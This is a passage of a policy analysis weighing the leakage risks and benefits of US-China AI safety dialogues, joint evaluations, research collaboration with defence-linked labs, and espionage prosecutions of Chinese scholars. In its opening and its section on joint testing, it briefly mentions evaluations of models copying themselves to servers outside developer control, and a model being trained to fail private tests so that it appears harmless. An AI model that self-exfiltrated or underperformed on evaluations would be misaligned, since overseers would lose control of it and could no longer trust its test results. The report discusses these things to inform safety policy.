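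Guest and Williams divide the capabilities that evaluations test into offensive ones, such as knowing how to build a bioweapon, and evasive ones, such as copying oneself to a server that the developer does not control. Someone who learns how to bring out an offensive capability also learns something about acquiring a weapon. A model that is good at escaping its operators seems less useful for attacking another country. Guest and Williams would therefore discuss evasive tests in technical detail, although they admit that tests of whether a model can survive and copy itself might help anyone build better AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

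That admission matters more now than it did in May 2024. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the use of agents during 2025, along with rising autonomy. A technique that gets a model to work alone for longer in a safety test would now also be valuable to a company that sells agents. The distinction between evasive and offensive tests still makes sense for weapons, but it no longer protects a commercial lead very well.

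The RAND research organisation's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends discussing risk management, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute, but avoiding technical matters, mainly because safety techniques are often dual-use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, can teach Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. A test of hacking skill could be used to train models to hack. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, has inspired a few designs that are more efficient, which especially helps developers who are short of advanced chips.

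RAND also argues that making a technology safer may lead its owner to use it more dangerously. In the 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It later withheld such technology from Pakistan, partly because officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it trusted the locks. Similarly, if AI became more controllable, China's army might rely on systems that are still too unreliable. But earlier contact between experts made sharing possible in the Soviet case, so RAND recommends meeting Chinese specialists now, even if the two sides only restate what they agree on. Americans might also learn something, since all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting when RAND wrote.

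One objection is that Chinese researchers will make most of the same discoveries themselves. RAND replies that even a few months' lead could be important, especially if progress accelerates. The objection does limit the possible harm, because a leaked technique saves a rival no more time than the rival would have needed to find it or get it elsewhere. But the harm could still be large. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a US House committee, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. A leak that saved three months on something essential would remove a large part of that lead, though most single techniques would save much less time.

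RAND's rule is fairly easy for a moderator to follow, because anyone can tell when a conversation turns technical, whereas judging whether an anomaly detection method has other uses takes expertise and some luck. But the rule would also exclude joint technical research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe. The better choice probably depends on who takes part. For academics working from published papers, RAND's rule sacrifices a lot of useful exchange for little protection, but it makes more sense for employees of leading AI companies.

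In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers who read both languages marked 430 relevant passages and labelled each by the risk or policy it discussed. Two authors then separately judged whether the countries' positions on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

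Chinese and American documents overlapped strongly on two risks, unreliable systems and users being told too little about them, and on two approaches, using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of interested groups. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and adversarial testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability. Documents on the same topic sometimes addressed different concerns. A Chinese government-linked institute tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In the American documents, the concern was whether AI would make it easier to build a chemical weapon.

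The study is a useful summary of official positions in early 2024, but it has some weaknesses. The authors did not calculate how consistently different readers labelled the same passage. Documents from the American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and a major source was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The authors also say that dialogue would not necessarily do the most good in areas where the two sides already agree.

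Overlap does not make a subject safe to discuss, either. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss testing for capabilities that affect national security, which is among the riskier subjects on the IAPS list. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different people. Officials can decide to tell a rival about a test result, which makes the disclosure intentional, but a professor at a Track 2 meeting has no authority to make that decision. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that scientists discuss subjects such as using AI to make AI safer, and that standards bodies discuss ordinary product safety.

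All these rankings are expert judgements. Nobody counted leaks or measured how much a rival gained from one. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which Heide and McGurk founded and which runs IDAIS, so people who organise dialogues wrote much of the literature on whether dialogues are safe. This is no reason to dismiss arguments that anyone can check, but it does make the rankings more useful for ordering an agenda than for showing that a meeting's total risk is acceptable. Laboratories could replace some of these judgements with measurements by testing a model with and without a particular technique. The difference in score would indicate how much a rival stood to gain from learning the technique.

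### A joint test of dangerous capabilities

If an American and a Chinese institute proposed to test together whether their countries' best models can carry out cyberattacks, a rival would learn something different from each part of the proposal. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information that the British and American safety institutes should share with a network of mostly friendly counterparts. Anything too sensitive for that network is presumably too sensitive for China.

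If the institutes use a published set of hacking exercises, neither side learns anything from the test questions. Private questions reveal which skills the testers find most worrying, and those modelled on a real bank or power grid could expose its weaknesses. Sharing private questions can also ruin the test, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to fail them and appear harmless. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure environments in which testers can run an evaluation while its questions stay private.

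Most of the capability diffusion would come from sharing the methods testers use to draw out what a model can do. Simply asking a model seldom shows the most it can do, so testers try different instructions, train it briefly on relevant examples and give it software that lets it work through many steps. A rival who learns which of these worked could try them on its own models almost immediately. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says that some research on assessing dangerous capabilities is of mutual interest, but that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods even with the network, but would freely share standards for which models to test and how.

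The risk in sharing a model's test scores is unintended capabilities disclosure, since nobody can learn how to build a model from them. The risk is small for a model already on sale, because a rival can buy access and run the test itself. If the model is unreleased, a rival can learn from its score how large the gap is and which defences need attention. The score might also suggest that a neglected line of research works. Thurnherr would withhold results from the network until the model's release, and would still consider afterwards how much detail to give. A low score also needs care, because it can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did a poor job.

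*Model access.* Letting a partner send questions to a public model gives it nothing a customer doesn't already have. Early access to an unreleased model reveals what the model can do, and enough recorded answers could help train a competing model. Handing over the weights would give away the model itself, and no later agreement could reverse that. Joint development is riskier still, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the risk of espionage "unacceptably high" if an adversary joined a project to build advanced models.

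The institutes could remove most of the danger by redesigning the exercise. They would agree on a written standard and practise together on an openly available model with harmless tasks. Each would then test its own country's models on its own computers and report only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. That answer would still disclose something about an unreleased model, but the purpose of the exercise is to give such warnings. This version would leak the least but also give the least assurance, because neither side could tell whether the other had tested thoroughly or reported honestly. Verifiable audits, which would let outsiders confirm a reported result, might eventually solve this problem, but the methods are immature.

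The incident line that the two governments announced in September raises a similar problem. Incident reporting is on RAND's list of safer subjects, and Thurnherr would share definitions of an incident by default but would withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies even from the network, because they can reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model. Designing the line is therefore much less likely to leak sensitive information than using it, and officials will have to decide in advance how much a notification should say.

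### Other ways the knowledge reaches China

A leak through a dialogue adds risk only if China could not easily have got the same thing elsewhere. Mahmood, who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, told Congress in April 2026 about several other routes. The largest by volume is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. OpenAI said that distillers had also begun to use its models to filter training data and imitate human feedback.

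Mahmood suggests that distillation may explain why Chinese models consistently stay a few months behind, because independent research would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. Published research and a lasting shortage of chips could also keep the gap steady. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

The clearest case of leakage involved theft. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 Ding took more than two thousand pages, including material on how Google runs its AI data centres, which is more detail than anyone could pass on in conversation at a conference. Hacking is another threat, and OpenAI has reported that a Chinese group sent deceptive emails to its staff. Mahmood also cites insiders who believe that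 foreign states regularly steal model weights, but that is hearsay and much weaker evidence than a conviction.

People also carry knowledge lawfully from one employer to another. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, founded in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. The United States gained from the laboratory too, because in 2015 a team there invented residual networks, a design that advanced AI everywhere. Mahmood treats hiring mainly as a danger. About 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the intelligence services. But that figure includes everyone who might come under pressure and doesn't show how many have passed on secrets. The same researchers also help to maintain the American lead.

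Technical knowledge can spread through open publication, without theft or recruitment. In 2017, six years before IDAIS first met, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of RAND's examples of a dual-use technique. Several companies also release open-weight models that anyone can download, which Casper and colleagues estimate to be three to twelve months behind the best closed ones.

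Compared with these routes, a few days of discussion once or twice a year looks like a minor source of technical detail. Dialogues could matter more for information that the other routes supply poorly. Distillation copies a released model's outputs, but it does not reveal what an unreleased model can do, what a company plans to try next, or which experiments failed. Companies have little reason to publish failures, yet Mahmood says that research and experiments consume most of the computing power at many leading developers. An engineer who mentions that a promising idea failed might save a competitor months of work. The IDAIS scientists are mostly academics and have few such secrets, but the 2026 Singapore document lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

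None of these works cites a leak of AI secrets through a safety dialogue. Mahmood, who had good reason to mention one, names distillation, insiders and hacking as the main routes. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that large leaks through dialogues have been rare. Companies can detect distillation in their usage records, and investigators found copied files in Ding's case. But a remark at dinner leaves no such record, and whoever benefits from it has no reason to report it.

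The published analyses also leave out the risk that attending makes people more vulnerable to espionage, which a careful choice of topics would not prevent. Guest and Williams explicitly set this risk aside. Someone could copy a participant's laptop in a Shanghai hotel, or befriend a young engineer at a workshop and ask for a favour a year later. The reported blackmail attempts by the China Reform Forum's officers are a precedent.

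### What Americans learn in return

Western participants can also learn about China from these exchanges. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that former senior American officials favoured new talks for this reason. One of them, Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export-control attaché at the embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society audience in San Francisco that dialogue was how Americans "get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. Chu argued that refusing to talk would prevent the United States from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

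This is a fair reply to critics who count only American losses, but it does not show that the United States comes out ahead. The two sides are likely to gain different things. Americans can download and examine many of China's best models, so they have less need for meetings to learn what those models can do. They know less about what Chinese officials fear, which tests those officials take seriously and who has influence in Beijing, and conversation is a good way to find out. Chinese visitors can read about American policy debates in the newspapers, but they cannot inspect American companies' unreleased models. Talks about policy, institutions and incidents should therefore favour the Americans somewhat, while talks about the methods and results of the newest tests would favour the Chinese.

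Chu was speaking about official talks, where each government expects the other to collect what information it can. Applying the same argument to scientists' meetings could do damage. A Chinese security officer who reads that Americans value dialogue for finding weaknesses to exploit has a reason to ask what Chinese scientists have been telling Americans.

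## Publication data on joint research with Chinese AI institutions

Joint research can be measured, unlike what people say in closed meetings, because scientists publish much of it and name their employers on each paper. Since 2024, congressional investigators, a research-security nonprofit and a human-rights group have used these affiliations to measure how often Western scientists work with Chinese institutions tied to the armed forces or the police. They have found thousands of joint papers, though few appear to concern AI safety.

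### How researchers count joint papers

*Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (2026) explains the method most fully. Stoff, Sava and Eads, who wrote it for the Center for Research Security & Integrity in Virginia, started with more than 200 Chinese laboratories that they knew or suspected did defence research, and collected each one's Chinese and English names. They then searched the publications database Dimensions for papers with at least one author at an American institution and one at a listed laboratory. They dropped papers with more than 15 authors, since people on such long lists may never have dealt with one another. They kept only laboratories that the Chinese state designates as defence laboratories, which left 45. Finally, they took grant numbers from the papers' acknowledgements and looked up the amounts on the US government's spending website.

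The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) also searched for joint papers, but used a much broader list of defence-linked institutions. Its *Fox in the Henhouse* (September 2025) covers Pentagon-funded research, and its *Containment Breach* (2025) covers Energy Department research. The committee counted military bodies, arms makers and every university that China's defence-industry regulator helps to run as defence-linked. Stoff and colleagues count at least 58 such civilian universities.

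For *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, the business-intelligence firm Strategy Risks examined who had published with two AI laboratories. One is Zhejiang Lab, which a provincial government founded with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. The other is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), which Shanghai Jiao Tong University set up in 2018. Despite the similar name, SAIRI is not the Shanghai AI Laboratory that hosted IDAIS. The Human Rights Foundation paid for the study and summarised it in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025).

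| Joint papers counted | Period | Total | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon-funded, with any Chinese partner | June 2023–June 2025 | about 1,400 | over 700 with defence-linked partners |
| Energy Department-funded, with any Chinese partner | June 2023–June 2025 | about 4,350 | about 2,200 with defence-linked partners |
| American authors with 45 defence laboratories | January 2019–July 2025 | 1,793 | 313 credit US federal funding |
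| Overseas authors with Zhejiang Lab or SAIRI | 2020–August 2025 | about 3,000 | out of 11,000 papers by the two laboratories |

The number of papers found depends largely on which institutions are listed. With a wider list of institutions that belong to the military or support defence research, Stoff had earlier found about 27,000 papers with American co-authors over nearly the same years, fifteen times as many as with the 45 laboratories. The committee's most striking finding was that about half the papers in both of its investigations had a defence-linked partner, but its broad definition of such partners makes this hard to interpret. If the institutions on its list produce about half of all Chinese research in those fields, about half of the joint papers would have a defence-linked partner even if American scientists paid no attention to military ties.

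The studies also do not independently confirm one another. The committee thanked Stoff and Eads for data and software, and all three used Dimensions. Some of the committee's figures have also changed. Its report gives over 700 defence-linked papers, while the House Select Committee on China's press release about the report, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives about 800. Ten months later the committee's chairman, Moolenaar (2026), in *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement*, put the report's total at about 2,400 papers instead of 1,400, without explaining the difference.

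The dollar figures are easier to misread than the counts. Stoff and colleagues found grants worth $943.5 million behind the 313 papers, nearly 72 per cent of it from the National Science Foundation. This is the full value of every grant the papers mention, or about $3 million per paper, and most of those grants presumably paid for other research too. It is not the cost of the joint work, as the headline of Bloomberg Government's *US Funded $1 Billion in Research With Chinese Labs, Report Says* (2026) could suggest. The figure also doesn't show that any money went to China. As Stoff and colleagues rightly note, it misses grants that scientists failed to acknowledge or whose amounts are not public. It therefore probably understates the total value of the grants involved while greatly overstating the cost of the collaboration.

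### How ASPI rates institutions

Only two of the 45 defence laboratories use the word "defense" in any of their English names. An American scientist who doesn't read Chinese could easily work with one of the others without knowing it was a defence laboratory. A common place to check is the China Defence Universities Tracker, a public database that ASPI launched in 2019 with US State Department funding. It now covers more than 180 institutions.

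According to *The 2025 expansion* (2025), ASPI rates an institution's risk as low, medium, high or very high by how close it is to the military and security services. ASPI considers how many defence laboratories and defence research topics the institution has, how closely it works with arms makers, which government agency supervises it, and whether anyone has linked it to espionage. ASPI sometimes adds other factors. Shanghai University got a high rating partly for its links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China Seas, which have little bearing on whether a joint paper on machine learning would help the army. ASPI has not rated the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has more than 140 institutes.

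A rating covers a whole university, so it cannot show how risky a particular project is. The tracker's first edition rated Tsinghua very high risk. That is a reason for care over joint work on robotics or hacking, but it is weak evidence about Xue Lan's policy institute. ASPI similarly calls the tracker "not a blacklist" and notes that a liberal arts college looking for a summer language course has less to worry about than a large research university.

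Government lists have legal force. In early 2025 the Trump administration blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted the IDAIS safety dialogue a year before. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) warned that this would make it harder for countries to work together on the risks of AI. Moolenaar says the Pentagon has since barred research it funds from involving entities on the government's restricted lists. If so, scientists cannot use Pentagon money for a joint safety project with the Academy, however harmless the topic.

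### How much of the joint work is AI safety research

None of these studies separates AI safety from other subjects. Three laboratories that specialise in materials for military aerospace account for a third of the papers that Stoff and colleagues counted, and AI is only one of several other fields they mention. All the papers in the Strategy Risks study come from AI laboratories, but the published examples are about tracking, imaging and recognising people or objects.

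The closest thing to a count of safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO trained a model to identify articles on AI safety, defined very broadly. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles published between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. About 30 per cent had authors at American organisations and 12 per cent at Chinese ones. The count leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and ETO did not check the authors against military lists. For its recent work on military ties, CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards. A contract is better evidence than a joint paper that an institution works for the army, but it gives no information about foreign partners.

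ETO's data also include more than 46,000 AI papers that Chinese and American researchers co-wrote over a decade, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). If 2 per cent of those were about safety, there would be roughly 900, or fewer than 100 a year. The true share could well be different, but other evidence also suggests that joint safety research is a small field. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers since 2017, but that most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. In the neighbouring field of AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counts 389 papers with American authors, only 13 of which also had Chinese authors.

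The number of joint safety papers with a military-linked partner must be smaller still, but nobody appears to have published it. Someone could count them by checking ETO's safety articles against Stoff's or ASPI's lists. The count would depend heavily on whether they classified Tsinghua as military-linked, because ETO ranks it fifth in the world for safety articles and first among Chinese institutions.

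### Whether a joint paper shows harm

COGR, an association of American research universities, has made the main case against treating these counts as evidence of harm. It reports concerns that one cannot tell from a shared paper how closely its authors worked together, or whether they meaningfully collaborated at all. Publication also takes time, so the employer named on a paper may not be the author's employer at the time of the research. Stoff and colleagues accept part of this criticism and call publication data "admittedly a crude measure".

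COGR further objects that about two years of the papers predate January 2021, when a presidential memorandum set new research-security rules. This objection is weaker, because Stoff and colleagues saw only a modest drop in 2024, and papers appeared at about the same rate in the first half of 2025. Scientific ties in general have weakened more. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* reports that Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in just over a quarter by 2025. COGR also notes that one of the study's authors is a lead investigator for the House committee.

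A university's total may reflect the work of very few people. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville had the most papers with the 45 laboratories, at 88. Most came from a partnership, apparently begun before 2010, between one senior professor and a metallurgy group at Central South University. The partnership merits examination because members of the Chinese group have led defence programmes, some of them classified, but the total is not evidence about Tennessee's computer scientists. *Chinese Defense Labs Exploit Nearly $1 Billion in US Research Funds* (Li, 2026) reports that the university did not respond to a request for comment.

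The same problem arises on the Chinese side. One case study by the House Select Committee on the CCP concerns two papers on neural mechanisms that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis wrote with colleagues at Peng Cheng Laboratory in China. The committee is worried because Peng Cheng runs ranges for practising cyberattack and defence, but it does not connect the neuroscience to them. In another, more troubling case, researchers in Texas and Arizona studied sequential decision-making with colleagues at two Chinese universities, including Beihang, which the United States blacklisted in 2001 over its work on rockets and drones. The US Navy had paid for the research through a grant for planning autonomous swarm missions. The paper uses standard mathematics that anyone can read, but both countries' armed forces plausibly have a use for the research.

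Beihang's engineers could have read the paper without helping to write it, because published results are open to everyone. A co-author mostly gains earlier access, practical know-how and the chance to ask why something failed. Publication counts don't measure this kind of capability diffusion. Americans may also gain. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* bases the finding in its title on data from more than 350,000 AI scientists, although strong researchers may simply be more likely to find partners abroad.

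The House committee obtained one piece of evidence about who gained, a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering that credits a 12-year partnership with an American professor for "leading China to develop new materials and technologies" for advanced weapons. This is much stronger evidence than a shared byline because the side that benefited acknowledged the gain. But Chinese institutions may exaggerate what a foreign partnership achieved. In 2018 the Chinese government said that exchanges between Cambridge and the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, would "greatly raise the nation’s power" in defence and other fields. According to Varsity's *Cambridge University deny accusations of inadvertently furthering Chinese military capabilities*, Cambridge replied that its physics laboratory had never had a project, grant or contract with that university,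 only a memorandum of understanding that lapsed the same year. The committee's document also concerns materials science, where a colleague's practical experience may matter more than it does in AI policy.

Even universities that the US government pays to improve research security appear in the data. Of the 11 in a National Science Foundation programme for this purpose, six had at least ten papers each with the defence laboratories, and Texas A&M had 49. FDD's *Recipients of Federal Research Security Funding Partnered With Chinese Military Universities* (2026) reports that Moolenaar has also alleged that scholars at the University of Washington, another grant recipient, published papers with Chinese military scientists on AI and other subjects. Stoff and colleagues see a systemic failure, but their study does not rule out the possibility that nearly any large American university would show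 up in such a search.

### Prestige for laboratories linked to surveillance

Joint research can draw a charge of complicity even when it is openly published. The Strategy Risks study described the core problem as the "shocking normalization" of security-linked laboratories as ordinary partners, rather than covert espionage, Fox News reported. On this view, a joint paper with MIT or Oxford legitimizes a laboratory, which may help it recruit scientists and win money even if its police partners learn nothing secret.

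Both laboratories have fairly specific ties to the security state. SAIRI's director, Lu Jun, is a senior scientist from China Electronics Technology Group, the state company that built the policing system behind mass detentions in Xinjiang. SAIRI also works with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reports that SAIRI signed contracts in 2024 with iFlytek and SenseTime, both under American sanctions over Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab's partners include six military institutes. These ties are much more informative than China's intelligence laws, which the study also cites, because those laws bind every Chinese organisation.

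The examples of joint research vary in strength. Carnegie Mellon and Zhejiang Lab worked on tracking several moving objects at once, with funding from the National Science Foundation and the US Navy, and police could use such methods to follow people through a crowd. The Human Rights Foundation also lists AlphaTracker, which it describes as capable of monitoring "individuals in crowded or obscured settings", but NTD calls it a tool for analysing animal behaviour. Its methods might carry over to people, though the scientists did not build it for that. The strongest case of a Western institution lending prestige is probably at the University of Bath, where a motion-research programme with $13 million of British public money formally named Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. This gave the lab the approval of the whole programme, which co-authorship with a single scientist may not.

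Nobody has measured whether such partnerships raised either laboratory's standing. Evidence that they did would be a grant application or recruitment notice that advertised the laboratory's foreign partners, followed by money or staff it would not otherwise have got. The moral argument against these partnerships does not require such evidence, because a university may refuse to partner with a laboratory that works with the Xinjiang police's suppliers whether or not its refusal would hinder them.

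The universities have said little in reply. Fox News approached MIT, Harvard and Princeton, and NTD reported that the organisations named in the study had not responded to its sister paper, The Epoch Times. The study also criticises AI ethics centres, because only two of about 30 publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation blames financial ties for much of the silence. That may be true of some centres, but others may avoid commenting on particular governments or may fear causing trouble for Chinese colleagues, and a count of statements does not show which reason applies.

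The complicity argument applies to safety research too. A joint paper on preventing AI accidents would help SAIRI's reputation at least as much as one on tracking crowds, and perhaps more, since it would make the institute look responsible.

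## Evidence on the danger to Chinese participants

Foreign partners can raise a Chinese laboratory's reputation, but they can also make its scientists look suspect to their own government, as happened after 1989 to people who had worked with George Soros's China Fund. Most of the recent evidence concerns journalists, economists and scholars of politics. The evidence on AI researchers consists mainly of reports of confiscated passports, which come from unnamed sources.

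### Permission to meet foreigners

Chinese academics need permission for most formal dealings with foreigners. They apply to their university's international office or, for some activities, to the government, under a procedure called *shenpi* ("review and approve"). *Chinese governance of International Academic Exchanges* (Zhang, 2022), a study for the LeidenAsiaCentre in the Netherlands, describes the system in detail. Zhang relied on policy documents and commentaries by Chinese scholars in the social sciences and humanities, and reports no interviews. The study is therefore good evidence of what the rules require, but weaker evidence of how strictly universities apply them.

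The travel rules are the most precise. A 2015 notice from the Ministry of Education limits work trips to five days in one country, eight days in two or ten in three, with few exceptions, and limits groups to six people. Staff may not accept invitations from foreign embassies in China. A four-day meeting like the one IDAIS held in Shanghai would fit within these limits if it took place abroad, but a Chinese guest would have little time to add a visit to a foreign laboratory. The limits came out of Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption and wasteful spending, so Zhang warns against reading them as a sign that the government wants fewer exchanges.

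By 2014 the anti-corruption campaign had also led to travel curbs on university leaders, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's expanding travel curbs are cutting off more state workers*. Since 2023, Party discipline rules have barred any member from getting approval for a private trip abroad and then quietly changing the itinerary.

Some rules have loosened. Around 2019 the ministry let 75 leading universities approve their own staff's foreign trips, though not international conferences. The pandemic then stopped nearly all travel, so Zhang could not tell whether the change had helped. It may not have, because universities that fear blame can be stricter than the ministry.

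Other rules look more like political caution. Since 2020 many universities have required staff to apply 15 days before joining a foreign online event and three months before organising one. These rules had almost identical wording in different parts of China, so Zhang thinks the government probably coordinated them. Scholars also need approval to speak to foreign media or attend an event that foreigners organise inside China.

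Zhang's strictest examples all come from Jia Qingguo, a former dean of international relations at Peking University. Jia complained in a 2021 policy proposal that some institutions made staff get approval before meeting any foreigner, bring at least one colleague and write a detailed record afterwards. Some allowed no more than two meetings a year with the same foreigner. Zhang calls these examples anecdotal and thinks they may reflect Jia's own field. Jia could evidently criticise the rules in public, but a junior lecturer might feel less free to.

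A code of conduct from 1981 goes further and forbids personal relations with foreigners. Zhang points out that most academic exchange of the past forty years could not have happened if officials had enforced it literally. But because nearly everyone breaks the rule, an official who later wants to punish someone can use it as a reason.

Zhang thinks that natural scientists face less political interference than social scientists, and that their universities worry more about classified projects and data leaving the country. Both concerns apply to AI safety, because the field includes public policy scholars such as Xue Lan as well as researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who build and test models that the government regards as strategic.

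### The wider definition of spying

Under China's 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, spying included stealing or illegally providing "state secrets or intelligence". In 2023 the legislature added other documents, data, materials and items related to national security or interests. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes in *China enacts updated counterespionage law increasing risks for multinationals operating in China* that the legislature did not define these, which leaves their interpretation to the authorities.

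Under the official English text of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a Chinese citizen can commit espionage by colluding with any overseas institution, organisation or individual, which would include a university or a think tank. The information must still be stolen, spied out, or bought or provided illegally, so discussing a published paper should be safe. Discussing unpublished material is riskier, because officials can decide whether it was a state secret after an investigation has begun, and a speaker may not be able to predict their decision.

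An unpublished test result showing that a Chinese model can help someone attack a power grid would plausibly count as data related to national security, so a Chinese participant who described it could be committing a crime. Western analysts want to keep such results off the agenda because they might reveal what American models can do.

The law also gives state security officers wide powers short of prosecution. They can examine a person's phone and computer with the approval of a city-level security chief, and people must answer their questions truthfully. Under Article 33, the national security authority can stop a citizen from leaving if it believes the person "may, after exiting China, cause harm to national security". It does not need to suspect the person of a past offence. This provision best fits a scientist with sensitive knowledge, although none of the published cases involving scholars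 is known to have been based on it.

### Dong Yuyu

The best-documented prosecution is Dong Yuyu's. Dong was a senior columnist at Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper. He was known for liberal commentary but was not a dissident, and in 2002 a state-run journalists' association gave him an award. He was a Nieman Fellow at Harvard in 2006–07 and later a visiting scholar at two Japanese universities. On 21 February 2022 Chinese authorities detained him while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat in Beijing, and they released the diplomat after a few hours.

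According to his family, the authorities held Dong in a secret location for half a year. They indicted him for espionage in March 2023, and a Beijing court sentenced him to seven years on 29 November 2024. The Beijing High Court rejected his appeal on 13 November 2025. *China upholds harsh 7-year prison sentence for journalist Dong Yuyu* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2025) reports that the decision is final and that the court gave no reasons. He is now 64 and had surgery for a cancerous lung tumour in August 2026. His son says in *Two years after sentencing in China, Dong Yuyu, NF ’07, remains consigned* (Tuttle, 2026) that prison officials still make him work eight or nine hours a day, five days a week.

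Nearly everything known about the court's reasoning comes from the family. The trial was secret, and the judge read the judgment aloud without giving the family or the lawyers a copy. *China sentences veteran journalist on espionage charges* (Feng, 2024) reported that, according to the family, the court had accused Dong of improperly sharing information with two Japanese diplomats, including Hideo Tarumi, the ambassador at the time. The judgment called the diplomats agents of an "espionage organisation", according to the family's account in AFP's *Chinese court rejects appeal by journalist jailed for espionage* (2025). Asked about the case, China's foreign ministry said the country is "ruled by law" and that people who commit crimes will answer for them.

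The American State Department and press-freedom groups call the charge baseless. Outsiders cannot check this, because the prosecution might have had unpublished evidence. But if the family's account is complete, the court treated an embassy's routine conversations with journalists as espionage. The prison sentence falls within the three-to-ten-year range that Chinese law sets for less serious cases, so the court does not seem to have thought that Dong did grave damage.

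Feng reports that Dong always disclosed his contacts with foreigners. The National Press Club in Washington, which has campaigned for his release, says the authorities had allowed these meetings for more than 20 years. This is the most worrying part of the case for people who attend dialogues with permission, because neither openness nor long toleration protected him. The authorities do not seem to have warned him that the limits had changed.

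The Press Club also feared that a conviction would turn foreign fellowships into evidence of spying. Chinese nationalists had said on social media that Dong's fellowships were enough to prove he was a spy, and some posted a list of Chinese Nieman Fellows and demanded investigations of them all. But the reported judgment concerns his meetings with two diplomats, not his time at Harvard. An AI scientist who attends a workshop with a dozen colleagues and university approval is safer than a liberal columnist who has a private lunch with an embassy official. Dong's case is most comparable to that of Chinese participants who go on to meet foreign officials alone, as people in Track 1.5 talks may do.

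### Yuan Keqin and Gao Shanwen

Yuan Keqin, a historian of international politics, had taught at Hokkaido University of Education in Japan for more than two decades but had kept his Chinese citizenship. He returned to China in May 2019 for his mother's funeral and disappeared. China's foreign ministry confirmed ten months later that he was under investigation for espionage, and he did not see a lawyer until May 2021. In January 2024, a court in Changchun sentenced him to six years in prison, and he lost his appeal.

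Human Rights in China's *Yuan Keqin, Japan-Based Scholar Jailed Seven Years in China on “Espionage” Charges* reports that investigators released Yuan's wife on condition that she fetch his computer, phone and research papers from Japan. She did so, thinking they would prove his innocence, but the authorities used the contents as evidence against him. Investigators could presumably use a foreign colleague's notes or messages in the same way if they obtained them.

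Caixin's *China Charges Ex-Professor at Japanese University With Spying for Tokyo* (2021) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that Yuan had "made a full confession to his crimes", but his supporters say he never confessed. They announced in May 2026 that he was free and living in Changchun, but they do not know whether he is allowed to return to Japan. Fan Yuntao, a Chinese scholar at Asia University in Tokyo, disappeared on a visit to China in February 2023. Times Higher Education's *Fears mount over detention of academics who travelled to China* (2024) reports that several other Chinese academics working abroad have vanished or been detained when they went home.

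The authorities had detained both Dong and Yuan by early 2022, so their alleged offences predate the 2023 revision of the law. Their cases show that the older definition was already wide enough to convict a man for what he told diplomats, but they do not show what prosecutors will do with the wider one.

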